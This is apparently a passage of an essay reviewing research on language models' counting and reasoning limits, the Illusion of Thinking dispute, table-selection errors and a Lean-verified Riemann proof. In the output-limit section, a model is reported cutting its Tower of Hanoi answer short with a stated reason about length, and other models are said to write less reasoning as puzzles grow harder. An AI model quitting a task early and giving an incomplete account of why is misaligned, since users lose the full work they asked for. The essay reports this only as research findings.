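Dai and Fan tested models on a task in which four objects repeatedly swap places. The model reads the list of swaps and reports where each object ends up. To answer in one pass, it has to combine all the swaps internally. When Gemma 4 26B had to answer immediately, it lost track from three swaps onward, although it could still report the last swap correctly. Of 13 models that can either reason first or answer immediately, 12 could follow more swaps when they reasoned, by a median factor of 4.6.

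The same models' counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07. Written steps therefore remove the single-pass limit only if the model can match each step to its place in the input. It can do this with numbered swaps but not with identical items. The theorems describe the limits of a single pass, but a whole system's abilities also depend on its written steps and tools, and on how well it uses them.

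### Answers that never reach the page

According to Ait Hou and colleagues, models that miscount short lists usually still have the right count internally and lose it late in the network. If so, the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability to count. Besides using probes, they examined how Qwen 2.5 32B answers for lists of 11 items. When they supplied the first digit, 1, the model assigned a probability of 89 per cent to 2 as the next digit and 11 per cent to the correct 1. Yet middle layers had favoured the correct digit before later layers overrode it.

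This explanation holds only if the model uses the count that a probe can read. Dai and Fan provide some evidence that models use an internal count. They replaced the internal states of the last 8 to 12 items in a sequence with those from a sequence of a different length, then let the model keep counting. gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the other sequence's count in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18.

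The explanation fails for sequences beyond a model's counting capacity. For these, Dai and Fan could not read the exact count from any layer they examined. In the earliest of these layers, the estimate still rose with the true count, but in most of the models at only a third to a half of the rate for shorter sequences. In the last layer, it fell as the true count rose. At these lengths, the models seem to represent the count only roughly, so there is no exact answer to lose.

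### Wrong rows and wrong sums

Yang and colleagues, like Trigg, attribute many errors to how models select data, before any calculation. The obvious test is to give a model only the rows it needs. If it then gets the total right, selection was the problem, but if the total is still wrong, calculation was at least part of it.

Arai and colleagues (2025) asked some questions about a whole series of figures and others about only certain years. GPT-4o got 50 per cent of the sums right for whole series and 48 per cent for selected years, so selecting the years made little difference. However, it always found the maximum of a whole series and made errors only when it had to select the years. The reasoning model o1 likewise got sums wrong only when it had to select the years.

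Once a model can calculate reliably, by reasoning or by running a program, most of its errors therefore come from selecting the wrong data. Some of these errors are slips, such as copying Derby's attendance into the Hull row. Others are still failures of reasoning, because selecting the right data can require judgement, such as when deciding whether a match at a borrowed stadium counts as a home match.

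### How a classifier shapes the categories

Claims such as "most errors come from choosing the wrong rows" depend on someone sorting the errors. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how much the sorting can affect the result. The study gave 12 models word problems in 11 languages from a multilingual version of GSM-Symbolic. Claude Sonnet 5 then inspected the models' written reasoning, including the reasoning behind 1,546 wrong answers, for signs of several kinds of failure.

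Two of the categories overlapped heavily. In "compositional collapse", the output mentions a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the output starts correctly, but a later step introduces an error that affects the rest. Both descriptions fit an output that lists the July match as part of the total, adds up the first four attendances correctly and then leaves July out.

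Half of the wrong answers showed signs of more than one category of failure. To give each answer a single label, a program checked the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. Collapse was the most common label in all 12 models when the program checked for it first, but drift was the most common in 11 of them when the program started with drift. Across all possible orders, the share of the same failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

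Beesetty also had native speakers judge 179 of the answers. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The native speakers and Claude agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (0.93), but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer showed collapse (0.09). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66, so people could apply the category fairly consistently. When Claude received the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64, so most of the disagreement had come from the original instructions.

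Some of the supposed reasoning failures were translation errors. In a problem about the share of puppies with spots, the Bengali and Chinese versions left out that one owner's 702 puppies were spotted, which changed the answer from 89 to 11 per cent. No model got the expected answer in either language, and the original inspector labelled most of these cases as collapse.

Research on tables has similar weaknesses. Alonso and Agirre recorded only the first difference between two logical forms, which biases their counts towards differences that appear early. Trigg used a language model to help summarise many of the errors. Their findings may still be right, but their estimates of how often each cause occurs are less certain than their accuracy figures. Giving a model the right rows and checking whether its total improves avoids this problem, because nobody has to interpret the model's reasoning.

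### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

Much of the recent argument about reasoning concerns puzzles rather than tables. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one
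- Checker Jumping: swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping
- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks

Simulators checked every move, and the models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The main comparisons were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 against V3. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero with or without it.

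Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills. They pointed out that near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, though they were well below their output limit. Giving a model the solution algorithm did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. One objection is clearly right. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition for River Crossing with N pairs and a boat for k people, which is solvable only if

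k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1

The tests with six or more pairs used a three-person boat, so they had no solution. A model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues replied that models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. That result is valid, but three pairs is the most that a two-person boat can get across, and a short solution can be hard to find.

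Lawsen also argued that models hit output limits. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, and Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move. The last two columns below show the chance of getting every move right if errors are independent.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens | All moves right, 0.1% error rate | All moves right, 1% error rate |
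|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | Practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

A 64,000-token limit leaves room to list every move in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to about 12 disks, but Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine. Output limits therefore don't explain the collapse, although models may have stopped early because the full answer would have been long.

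The table suggests a simpler explanation for much of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate of 1 per cent per move would take accuracy from 73 per cent at five disks to 8 per cent at eight. Accuracy can therefore drop sharply as disks are added without any sudden change in the model. If the models had trouble following the algorithm rather than finding it, that would also explain why supplying it did not help. However, a constant error rate does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* suggests that they implicitly recognised that they could not finish.

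Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They mostly succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, but there were few trials. The models could also have recalled the program, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. A puzzle with unfamiliar rules would better test whether they can work out a method.

### Having a method and carrying it out

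Separating competence (having a correct method) from reliable execution (carrying it out without a mistake) makes the dispute easier to settle. A model that writes a correct program to average a column has a method for averages, even if it can't add up 500 attendance figures by itself. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from their actual speech, which includes slips.

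The distinction can also excuse any failure, because if every wrong answer counts as poor execution, no result could show that a model lacks a method. A claim of competence should be backed by evidence that the model succeeds on short inputs, that its method also works on unfamiliar problems, and that a program or written steps remove most of its errors on long inputs. GPT-2 fails the first test for sums and averages, since it could not state them even for small tables. o1 got every sum over a whole series right, which is good evidence of a working method.

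Comparisons across models also suggest the two abilities are partly separate. Dai and Fan found a correlation of only 0.24 between counting capacity and scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Counting capacity was more closely related to the length of tasks a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, with a correlation of 0.74 across 24 models after controlling for general capability.

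The relationship between counting capacity and task length makes sense if long tasks depend on reliable execution. But Dai and Fan found it by searching through 66 benchmarks. It held after they corrected for the size of the search, but adding counting capacity to a general capability score did not clearly improve predictions of task length. They do not claim that a model has to count well to do long tasks.

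### A famous proof and a lost count

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. Yet in Dai and Fan's tests that year, Claude Fable 5 lost count of identical symbols after 317, and no model got beyond 627. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains the term using a small language model trained on a sliding-tile puzzle.

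The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a model made only one error per million lines, its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt would be about 1 in 24 million. But the model did not have to avoid every mistake, because the checker produces an error message when a step is invalid, and the model can then try again.

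The final check was also independent of the model. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Nobody had to follow the argument to know that the proof was correct, and Landymore (2026) puts the proof's length at about 60,000 pages in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

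The models had none of this support in the counting test. They could not run code, and they got no signal when they lost their place. Their miscounts therefore don't cast doubt on a proof that other programs have checked. The proof also doesn't show that the model could count 700 symbols unaided, because proving the theorem did not require it.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. He adds that the work relied on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which have no equivalent in fields like medicine. But heavy guidance is not always necessary. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

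Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree about how far this success will extend, but both connect it to checking. Table descriptions are only partly checkable. A program can establish that the average attendance was 10,000, but checking automatically that a sentence says exactly what the program calculated is harder, and checking that the average was worth mentioning is harder still.

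### People without pencil and paper

The fairest comparison for a model that has to answer immediately is a person who has to state a number after a brief look. Most people can tell at a glance how many objects they see only up to about four, and beyond that they have to count or estimate. A person who looked briefly at 300 identical letters would almost certainly get the number wrong, and nobody would conclude that this person can't reason.

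Distraction also seems to affect both. When Dai and Fan had Claude Sonnet 5 count while following a chain of pointers, in which each entry gives the location of the next, its counting capacity fell to 67 per cent of the usual level. The evidence is limited, since only one of the extra tasks clearly reduced Sonnet's capacity.

The comparison is less favourable to a model that can reason in writing, because that model already has something like pencil and paper. Dai and Fan remark that a person with a pencil has no limit in this task. The person can mark the items directly, by crossing out each letter or drawing a line after every tenth. A model can't mark its input, and although it could write out a marked copy, models also make mistakes when they copy long sequences.

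Models also tend to fail abruptly when a row of letters reaches a certain length. A person counting by eye might skip or repeat a letter now and then, so their errors would grow gradually as the row got longer. Replacing the commas between the letters with section signs can cut a model's counting capacity severalfold, but would probably make little difference to a person.

Above all, human ability is a poor guide to what else a model can do. Anyone able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis could also count 700 letters on a page, given time and a pencil, but a language model's success at a harder task doesn't guarantee success at an easier one, so users have to test the easier task separately. People who lose count often notice and start again, whereas Dai and Fan describe the models' failure as silent. A table description can state a wrong total as confidently as a right one.
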